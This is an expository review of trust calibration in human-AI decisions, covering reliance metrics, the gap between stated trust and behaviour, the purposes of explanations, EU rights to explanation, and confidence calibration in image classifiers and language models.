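Her final answers match the classifier's in 89 cases, but in 70 of those she had given the same answer before she saw the advice. The switch fraction leaves those 70 out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer, here 19 out of 30, or 63%. This measures the classifier's influence better, but it does not distinguish the 15 times she was right to switch from the 4 times she was wrong.

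For answers that are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If the dermatologist first estimates a 30% chance of melanoma, the classifier estimates 70%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she fully adopted it. The formula is undefined if her first answer equals the advice, and like the switch fraction, it does not measure whether the advice was good.

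Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios in 2023 that do take account of whether the advice was right. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the user starts out wrong and the advice is right, and relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the user starts out right and the advice is wrong. For the dermatologist:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%$$

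$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be interpreted together. A user who always switched to the AI's answer would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a user who never switched would score the reverse. An explanation that helped users spot errors should raise at least one ratio without lowering the other. If it raised relative AI reliance from 75% to 90% but cut relative self-reliance from 60% to 30%, it would mostly have made users more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

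The two ratios are more precise, but they leave out most of the data. Only 30 of the 100 cases count towards either ratio, and relative self-reliance depends on just 10. If she had judged 15 lesions instead of 100, only one or two would have counted towards relative self-reliance, far too few to describe her individually. Researchers therefore have to pool many users, and the pooled figure can hide large differences between them.

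The two-step protocol may also change the reliance it is meant to measure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that people over-rely less on AI if they must commit to an answer before seeing its advice. If a clinic's classifier shows its score as soon as the image appears, a two-step experiment could underestimate how often doctors there follow wrong advice.

### How scores can rise while discrimination falls

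Researchers often report only how many final answers were right, which can be misleading when they want to know whether explanations helped users judge advice. For example, a study might have 100 cases with two possible answers each, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The advice is right in 80 cases. Without explanations, users follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and get 68 answers right. With explanations, they follow 85% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, and get 75 answers right. The number of right answers rises even though users reject less of the wrong advice.

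| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Final score | 68 | 75 |
| Gap between right and wrong advice followed | 30 points | 20 points |
| Score if the advice is right on only 40 cases | 64 | 55 |

The explanations raise the score by 7 points, so a paper could truthfully report that they improved decisions, even though users with explanations are worse at telling right advice from wrong. These users score higher only because they follow more of both the right and the wrong advice, and most of the advice is right. Users who followed every recommendation without checking it would have scored 80.

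The weakness shows when the advice gets worse. If it is right on only 40 cases and users keep their habits, those without explanations score 64 (28 from following right advice and 36 from rejecting wrong advice). Those with explanations score 55 (34 and 21). In general, if the advice is right in a proportion $a$ of cases, the explanations change the score by

$$15a - 25(1-a) = 40a - 25 \text{ points}$$

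so they help as long as the advice is right more than 62.5% of the time and do harm below that. An experiment with a single accurate model would never reveal this. Real users might change their habits, of course, especially if the explanations looked stranger as the advice deteriorated. Whether they do is a question for experiments in which the model changes.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo and colleagues compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, draws the correct conclusions from it and always picks the option with the best expected result. Their framework separates two reasons users can fall short of this benchmark. Users can follow advice too often or too rarely overall, which is misplaced reliance. They can also follow it in the wrong cases because they fail to tell good advice from bad.

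For simplicity, the ideal decision-maker in this example can spot every error and scores 100. Users without explanations follow the advice 64 times. Someone who followed it 64 times but chose the cases perfectly would score 84. So these users lose 16 points by following the advice too rarely, and another 16, from 84 down to 68, by choosing the wrong cases. Users with explanations follow the advice 81 times, and perfect choices at that rate would score 99. Explanations therefore cut the loss from following the advice the wrong number of times to 1 point, but raise the loss from choosing the wrong cases to 24.

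The benchmark would be lower than 100 because the image and the explanation rarely contain enough information to expose every error. Researchers also have to decide how much each outcome matters. The scores above treat all mistakes alike, but missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole. A dermatologist who sensibly follows nearly every alarm for this reason may look over-reliant in a simple count of errors.

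### Three views of appropriate reliance

With so many measures, two studies of appropriate reliance may not be studying the same thing. For their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They kept 22 papers from 729 search results and grouped them by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten papers take what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final answer matter. Ten take the appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two take the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

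The views classify the same behaviour differently:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
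| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

A dermatologist who corrects her mistake after good advice from a model has done what the designers hoped. This counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as a kind of over-reliance under the dominance view. A reader who compared rates of "over-reliance" from two papers that take different views could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

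The views also differ on cases where the dermatologist and the classifier both miss a melanoma. The appropriateness view excludes these cases because the advice did not change her answer. That makes sense for isolating the effect of advice, but the classifier's agreement may have reassured her when she would otherwise have asked a colleague. The traditional view counts these cases as over-reliance, even though she might have made the same mistake without the classifier. Neither view handles these shared errors very well, though they may be the most dangerous kind for a hospital.

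The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 of the 22 papers. Thirteen papers measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), but only eight measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty used the two-step protocol, sometimes alongside a concurrent one.

The participants are a bigger limitation than the formulas. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and the average number of participants was about 309. The tasks included sorting pictures of birds, solving logic puzzles and finding a way through mazes. Seven papers used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that such results may not carry over to people who know the subject and have something at stake. A crowd worker who follows bad advice about a bird loses a small bonus at most,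 and has little knowledge to help them challenge the advice. An expert could rely on the AI either more or less than a novice does.

Most of the studies also measured reliance in one-off interactions. Raees and Papangelis list changes in system performance and in reliance over time among the gaps in the research, and trustability concerns both. A relative self-reliance of 60% in one session does not show whether the same users would become more careful if an update made the model worse.

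### Gaps between stated trust and reliance

Trust ratings predict what people say they will do, but they do not predict behaviour well. In the study of cars, assistants and medical apps, a statistical model that included trust ratings explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to follow the system. This is a strong result, but people had only read about the system, and they rated their trust and their intentions one after the other on seven-point scales. People who have just reported confidence in a system are likely to say they would follow it.

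Porter and Fealing compared scores on the TOAST questionnaire with actual choices. Their 294 online participants sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges from pictures of empty casings, with help from a simulated assistant called Helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. After the first round, scores had fallen among people with the less accurate Helper and stayed about the same among people with the more accurate one, so the scores did reflect Helper's accuracy. In the next round, participants decided whether to sort each set of four pictures themselves or leave it to Helper, knowing that each mistake would carry a penalty of between 1 and 100 points. Porter and Fealing calculated how steeply each person's preference for sorting by hand rose with the penalty. The correlation between this slope and the final TOAST score was −0.03, practically zero.

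They suggest that the random order of the penalties may have obscured a connection. The choice of measure may also have obscured it, because someone who always used Helper would have the same slope, zero, as someone who never used it. TOAST did not predict how people responded to higher stakes, but it might still have predicted how often they used Helper.

People can also have good reasons to rely on something they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who knew the subject and where learners go wrong, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI made things up and was bad at mathematics, but they used it a lot because it was available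 at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. One student admitted to probably using it more than they should.

Pal and colleagues interviewed only eight students about their own habits and did not observe how they study, so the study cannot establish how common this is. But the interviews show that trust and reliance can have different causes. Making the AI more accurate might raise these students' trust, and warning them about its errors might lower it, with little effect on how much they use the AI in either case.

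The gap need not be irrational either. The student who worried about overuse also mentioned being able to check the AI's answers in private. Someone who checks an answer before using it is less vulnerable to mistakes, and so needs less trust to rely on it, by Jacovi and Miller's definition. Counting only how often students consulted the AI would not show whether they checked its answers. Counting how often they acted on wrong answers would be a more informative measure of reliance.

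A researcher who tested explanations using only questionnaires might report that the explanations had failed because trust ratings fell, even if both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios rose.

### Objections to trust calibration as a goal

Benk and Sokol argued in October 2026 that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it does not suit, an objection that better measures would not resolve. They borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known and it is clear what counts as a good result. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknown or unclear. Benk and Sokol think calibration is useful for small-world problems, but they object that experimenters take large-world problems, such as medical or financial decisions, and simplify them until there is one right answer to agree or disagree with.

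Some researchers distinguish three levels of decision. At the lowest level, a person chooses between options, such as removing a mole or watching it. At the next, the person chooses how to decide, such as by following a rule, waiting, asking a colleague or delegating to an AI system. At the highest, the person settles what the goals and options are. Trust calibration concerns only whether to delegate. A dermatologist could have perfectly calibrated trust in her classifier and still decide poorly because she never asked whether her elderly patient wanted surgery.

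Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration needs a fixed standard, but an AI system may change its users' beliefs and goals. A clinic that starts using a classifier to find more melanomas might come to care more about avoiding unnecessary operations, because its monthly report shows how many there were. The classifier would then look better or worse without having changed. They similarly object that Guo and colleagues' benchmark works only if the value of each outcome is already settled.

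Judging the process of a decision instead of its result is hard to put into practice, as the proponents of this approach admit. It would be a mistake to give up measures based on results where they apply. For example, a dermatologist who discusses surgery wisely with her patient still has a problem if she cannot tell when her classifier is wrong about a melanoma.

Benk and Sokol distinguish uncertainty that nobody can resolve from ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown but discoverable. When a hospital changes the camera it uses with a lesion classifier, it creates ambiguity, which it could resolve by comparing the classifier's answers with laboratory results for a few hundred lesions. Until it does, researchers can record how often a clinician follows the classifier's advice, but they cannot calculate how often the clinician should follow it.

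## Why users want to know the reason for a decision

A dermatologist who asks why a classifier returned "melanoma" may be deciding whether to believe it. She may also want to explain the result to the patient, learn to recognise such moles herself, or be able to justify her decision if a colleague questions it later. A questionnaire about trust would miss most of these reasons.

### Contrastive questions

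*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), published in a journal in 2019, surveys more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy about how people explain things to each other. Miller criticizes most researchers who build explanations for AI for relying on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. Miller later helped write the definition of warranted trust.

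According to the review, people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unspoken. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. But it is a bad answer if they mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning", because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

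The same problem arises with a classifier. Suppose, for simplicity, that each raw number is a sum of contributions from three features of the mole:

| Feature | Melanoma | Ordinary mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark colour | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Irregular border | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Smooth surface | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Raw number | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the softmax formula, the ratio of two shares depends only on the difference between their raw numbers:

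$$\frac{p_{\text{melanoma}}}{p_{\text{mole}}} = e^{2-1} \approx 2.7$$

Dark colour contributes most to the melanoma score, but it contributes nearly as much to the score for an ordinary mole. If the dermatologist expected an ordinary mole, the main reason for the result is the irregular border, which accounts for 0.9 of the 1.0 difference between the two scores. If she expected a keratosis, the main reason is the smooth surface, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.0 difference. An explanation of the melanoma score alone would emphasise the dark colour and answer neither question. Contributions in a real deep network rarely add up this neatly, but its designers still have to find out or guess which foil the user has in mind.

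People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them. They want one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence which causes they select. But if a short explanation of a classifier's result mentions only the mole's border, the dermatologist will not find out that the ruler beside the mole also affected the result.

Some contrastive questions ask why a model's decision about the same object changed over time. A dermatologist might ask why the classifier called a mole harmless in January and suspicious in June. The mole may have grown, or the clinic may have bought a new camera. A heat map for the June image alone would not answer the question. Questions of this kind matter most for trustability.

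### Checking a surprising answer

Most of Miller's evidence is about people explaining everyday events to other people. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) asked what people want from AI. The researchers recruited 32 adults around Vancouver, aged 19 to 73, with no technical knowledge of it. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, estimate their diabetes risk, choose a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. The researchers interviewed them and had them select and sort cards showing twelve kinds of information, such as similar cases, decision rules and accuracy figures.

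The most basic reason people gave for wanting explanations was to verify the AI's prediction. When the prediction contradicted their expectation, most wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of the main features so they could compare the AI's reasoning with their own. Some who felt sure of their own judgment lost trust in the AI and didn't seek an explanation. When the prediction matched their expectation, people were less interested in the reasons, and one participant would "not even waste my time" on them.

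As Miller's account predicts, users tend to ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them, which saves effort. But when users make the same mistake as the model, its decision doesn't surprise them, so they are likely to miss the error because they don't ask for an explanation.

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) also started with surprising predictions. It reports interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who seemed well. Clinicians repeatedly said they needed to know which features of the patient had driven the prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgment.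 One senior emergency clinician said that if a model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

The clinicians studied by Tonekaboni and colleagues had little time. Seeing similar past patients' cases seemed useful for working out a diagnosis, but not during an emergency. The researchers concluded that counterfactuals would also distract intensive care staff when they have to act at once. The clinicians were a convenience sample who already knew about medical AI, so other clinicians might ask for simpler information or have more doubts about using a model at all.

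The Vancouver participants could not always judge the reasons an AI might give. One said they lacked the medical knowledge to assess how it had predicted diabetes, so "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine". Relying on accuracy in this case is sensible, and is an example of what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust.

### Knowing where a model fails

An explanation of one prediction may not help a user anticipate the next mistake. Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a deep network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the model was good and bad at, what its "subjective point-of-view" was and what its designers had optimised it for.

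They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade tumours severely can allow for it. She could do the same with a model if she knew that its designers had set a low threshold so that it would miss few cancers.

The Toronto clinicians also wanted to know when a model might fall short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it underperformed, but whether they kept using it would depend on whether it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. One woman in Vancouver knew that many medical studies had not specifically examined women. She wanted the AI to tell her if the research behind her diabetes prediction had mostly covered another group, which would in effect be a warning about distribution shift.

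Some users test a model's limits themselves. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Four had tried to fool it, for example with the sounds of other animals or with bird impressions. Two had altered their input, such as by shortening a recording or removing the location, to see how the answer changed. These are amateur versions of the black-box interaction that Shen recommends. Eight users also wanted the app to show how confident it was. The researchers had not yet shown them any example explanations, so the examples did not prompt these ideas.

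Telling users about a model's limits can also improve the model. Cai, Winter and colleagues describe a team that wrote introductory materials for pathologists who would use an AI assistant to grade prostate cancer. Writing the materials changed the team's understanding of what users needed and fundamentally changed how the team developed and assessed the model. In a study, the materials also affected the pathologists' strategies for using the assistant. The work could have made the assistant more trustworthy even if the pathologists' trust in it had stayed the same.

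### Learning and getting better results

Kim and colleagues then showed the Merlin users three of the app's real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake no person would make. The researchers added mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, including heat maps and similar photos, and asked the users how they would use them.

Fourteen of the 20 said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and only seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give it better photos or recordings, and three wanted to send useful feedback to the developers. These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so they aren't reliable percentages for all users. Kim and colleagues suspect that people wanted to learn from Merlin because it has expertise that most of them lack. An experienced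 loan officer might see less to learn from a credit-scoring model.

Users who want to learn from a model need a different kind of explanation from users who want to check it. Suppose Merlin recognises a duck mainly by the water around it. A faithful heat map would highlight the water. Users would learn from it that the app might fail on a duck in a field, but they would learn nothing about ducks. A description of the duck's bill would be more useful for learning about ducks, but it would mislead users about how the app recognised this one.

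Another major reason the Vancouver participants wanted explanations was to improve their results. People given a high predicted risk of diabetes wanted to know how to reduce it, so they looked for features they could change, such as weight, and ignored their age. Jin and colleagues found that most participants assumed, without good grounds, that the features in an explanation caused the outcome. A model might predict diabetes partly from how often someone visits a doctor, because people who are already ill go more often. Going less often would lower the predicted risk without making the person healthier, and could even harm them. Only a few participants asked for stronger evidence before acting on an explanation in this way.

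### Justifying decisions and assigning responsibility

The Toronto clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Miller distinguishes a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision was actually made. A dermatologist can justify removing a mole by pointing to its irregular border, even if the classifier flagged it because of an ink mark. Her justification might be medically sound and satisfy the patient, but it wouldn't help her judge whether to trust the classifier the next time it flags a mole.

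People need more than a justification to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. If a classifier labels a melanoma "benign" and the patient goes home, an investigator needs to know what produced that result. Perhaps the developers trained the classifier on too few images of that type of melanoma, the hospital changed its camera without testing it, or the dermatologist ignored a warning. The investigator needs this information whether or not they trust the classifier.

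Some people want reasons so that they can challenge a decision. One Vancouver participant imagined an insurer using the diabetes prediction to raise premiums or refuse cover, and wanted to know what the prediction was based on "to discredit it".

### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this means in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet she had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

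The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

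The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible account of the customer's payment history would not meet that requirement if the assessment depended on her address. A company that uses a deep network may have difficulty complying, because it first has to find out what the network relied on.

The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted this broadly. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract. A customer has less protection if a loan officer weighs the score with other evidence and makes up her own mind.

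Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, and the system's maker must supply the information needed for it.

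The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which most of the Act was due to apply. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *Article 113* of the amended Act now sets a date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, but it does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

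The right may be weak in practice until December 2027. The postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk and those requiring makers to give organisations instructions about how a system works. A bank that receives a request before then might lack the information to answer it, or might argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would not normally help a patient in an EU clinic whose melanoma a classifier missed, because the article covers only systems listed in Annex III. Such a classifier usually comes under the Act as a medical device, through Annex I. The patient might have a claim under the GDPR if no doctor took part in the decision.

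### Which purposes concern trust

Researchers have proposed many other uses for explanations. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and listed 29 aims, which they matched to users, developers, organisations that deploy systems, regulators and people affected by decisions. Trust, for example, is an aim of users and deployers, while fairness matters most to regulators and people affected. Developers want to find bugs, and regulators want to know who is accountable. One person can belong to several of these groups. When a publication did not say who held an aim, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense to decide.

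The purposes that came up in the interviews and the law differ in how much they depend on trust:

| Purpose | Example | What the explanation must provide | Role of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying one case | A dermatologist doubts a "melanoma" result | Faithful reasons that she can judge | Trust in this result should rise or fall |
| Predicting failures | A pathologist is about to start using a model | The model's limits and the conditions it suits | Trust should differ between types of case |
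| Contesting a decision | A customer challenges a refused contract | The data and principles actually applied | She need not trust the model at all |
| Assigning responsibility | A hospital investigates a missed melanoma | What produced the result, and who could have prevented it | Trust may change, but that is not the aim |
| Learning | A birdwatcher wants to tell two finches apart | Accurate information about finches | She needs some trust in the lesson, but it need not change |

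An explanation can therefore be worth giving even if it doesn't change how much the user trusts the system. Suppose the Austrian customer found out that the credit agency had confused her with somebody else. She could have the record corrected and get her contract, but still distrust automated credit assessments as much as before.

The people who provide an explanation may want something different from the people who receive it. Miller observes that a designer who wants to create trust might sometimes put persuasion ahead of giving the true cause. A less likely explanation could be more convincing and lead people to act in a beneficial way, but the trust it produced would be unwarranted.

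Interviews are a good way to discover purposes that researchers had overlooked, such as learning about birds, but people cannot reliably predict whether an explanation would improve their judgment. Several Merlin users said they would feel more confident in an identification if a heat map showed that the app had based it on the right things. The researchers had drawn the heat maps themselves and told participants that the maps did not show how Merlin really works, so the interviews could not establish whether real ones would help people catch its mistakes. In Vancouver, participants said in 231 of 279 responses that the explanations they had assembled from cards met their goal. They were working with paper prototypes and imaginary decisions, so the researchers had no results to check these judgments against.

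Much of the wider literature has the same gap. In Langer and colleagues' review, 78 publications connect explanations with trust, but 67 of them do not test the connection empirically. Of the 11 that test it, two found evidence that explanations had an effect on trust, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

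## What tests without users show about confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score or a heat map can help a dermatologist judge a classifier's answer only if it carries information about that answer. If the score is 90% for right and wrong answers alike, no user could use it to tell them apart. Researchers can check whether scores and explanations are informative by testing the model alone. Measures of calibration need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Tests of explanations compare an explanation with what the model does. Users may still ignore or misread a signal that passes such tests, but one that fails gives them no sound basis for adjusting their trust.

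### Expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of the answers it gives with that confidence are right:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To estimate how far a model falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

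$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total.

Suppose a clinic's classifier labels 100 images, each with 90% confidence, and gets 90 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The clinic then buys a new camera, and on the next 100 images the classifier still reports 90% confidence but gets only 70 right. Its ECE is now 0.2. If its confidence had also dropped to 70%, the ECE would have stayed at 0, and the dermatologist would have seen the drop on her screen.

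A classifier can have an ECE of 0 and still be overconfident on some kinds of images. Suppose 80 of the 100 images show moles on the back, where the classifier is right 76 times, and 20 show the sole of the foot, where it is right 14 times. It is right on 90 images overall, so if it gives every image a confidence of 90%, its ECE is 0. But its accuracy on feet is 70%, so its confidence there is 20 points too high.

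A model can also get a perfect ECE by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, which is useless for deciding which answers to doubt. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 images out of 100. The first always gives 80% confidence. The second gives 100% on 60 images, all of which it gets right, and 50% on the other 40, half of which it gets right. Only the second classifier's confidence scores could help a dermatologist decide which lesions to examine again, yet both classifiers have an ECE of 0. Their Brier scores are 0.16 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

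### Image classifiers under shift

Calibration became a prominent concern in deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a set of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the error that training minimizes by raising the network's confidence, which makes it overconfident on new images.

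They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the raw numbers 2, 1 and 0 give 51% for melanoma instead of 67%. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of images they kept out of training. This cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose $T$ came from the same source as the test images, and images from a new camera violate that assumption.

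In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared temperature scaling with several other methods on images distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five levels of strength. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions, but its calibration error rose sharply for stronger ones. On data about clicks on online adverts, with some values randomly replaced, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than no correction.

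Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did best on most tests. A likely reason is that networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on strange ones, so their average is less confident. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Even ensembles got worse when the data shifted, though, and most methods gave confident answers to images unlike anything in the training data.

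A hospital therefore cannot assume that a classifier it found well calibrated in January will still be so with a new camera in June. Until it has laboratory results for the new images, it has little basis for judging how much to discount a score of 90%.

### Language models' stated confidence

Language models can state their confidence as a number, which lets researchers test commercial systems whose internal probabilities are hidden. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

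A more troubling pattern is not visible in that average. In one of the tests, LifeEval, the models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than their accuracy. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the real probability. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was only 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. This pattern resembles the poor resolution that Lee and See describe in people's trust. It is a problem when conditions change, because a shift usually makes the task harder.

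Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the other models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

Some newer models are better still, at least on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, which scored 0.367.

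The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration differ, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This comparison is weak evidence because the two leaders' scores are the same to three decimal places. The human volunteer's results are better evidence. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, 12 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the volunteer must have made up for the extra mistakes by being less confident about them.

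Good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 very difficult academic questions. When it came out, models typically got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. As of late 2026, the leading model on its public table gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, gets 46.4% right, with an error of 51 points. Another model has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of only 20 points, so the test's difficulty alone doesn't explain Gemini's error.

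These errors are not directly comparable with ECE, because Scale Labs squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The questions also make models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary ones, because the organisers kept only questions that several leading models had answered wrongly. A gap of 39 points is unlikely on ordinary questions, but a specialist asking obscure ones might see something close to it.

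### Training models to predict their own errors

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, so their confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had kept out of the training.

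The researchers then looked at what the models had learned. On questions close to the training data, confidence tracked accuracy. On more distant ones, it mainly tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option over the others:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

$M$ is the number of options, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency ranges from 0, when the model gives each option the same probability, to 1, when it always picks the same option. For one model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

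Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy on subjects where a model tends to pick the right option every time. It fails when the model strongly favors a wrong option. If a model gives a wrong option 97% of its probability and each of the other three 1%, its chance of answering correctly is 1%, but its consistency is 88%. Yax and colleagues found many questions of this kind, on which the trained models' confidence was far too high. Users most need a warning about these errors, because asking the model again would produce the same wrong answer.

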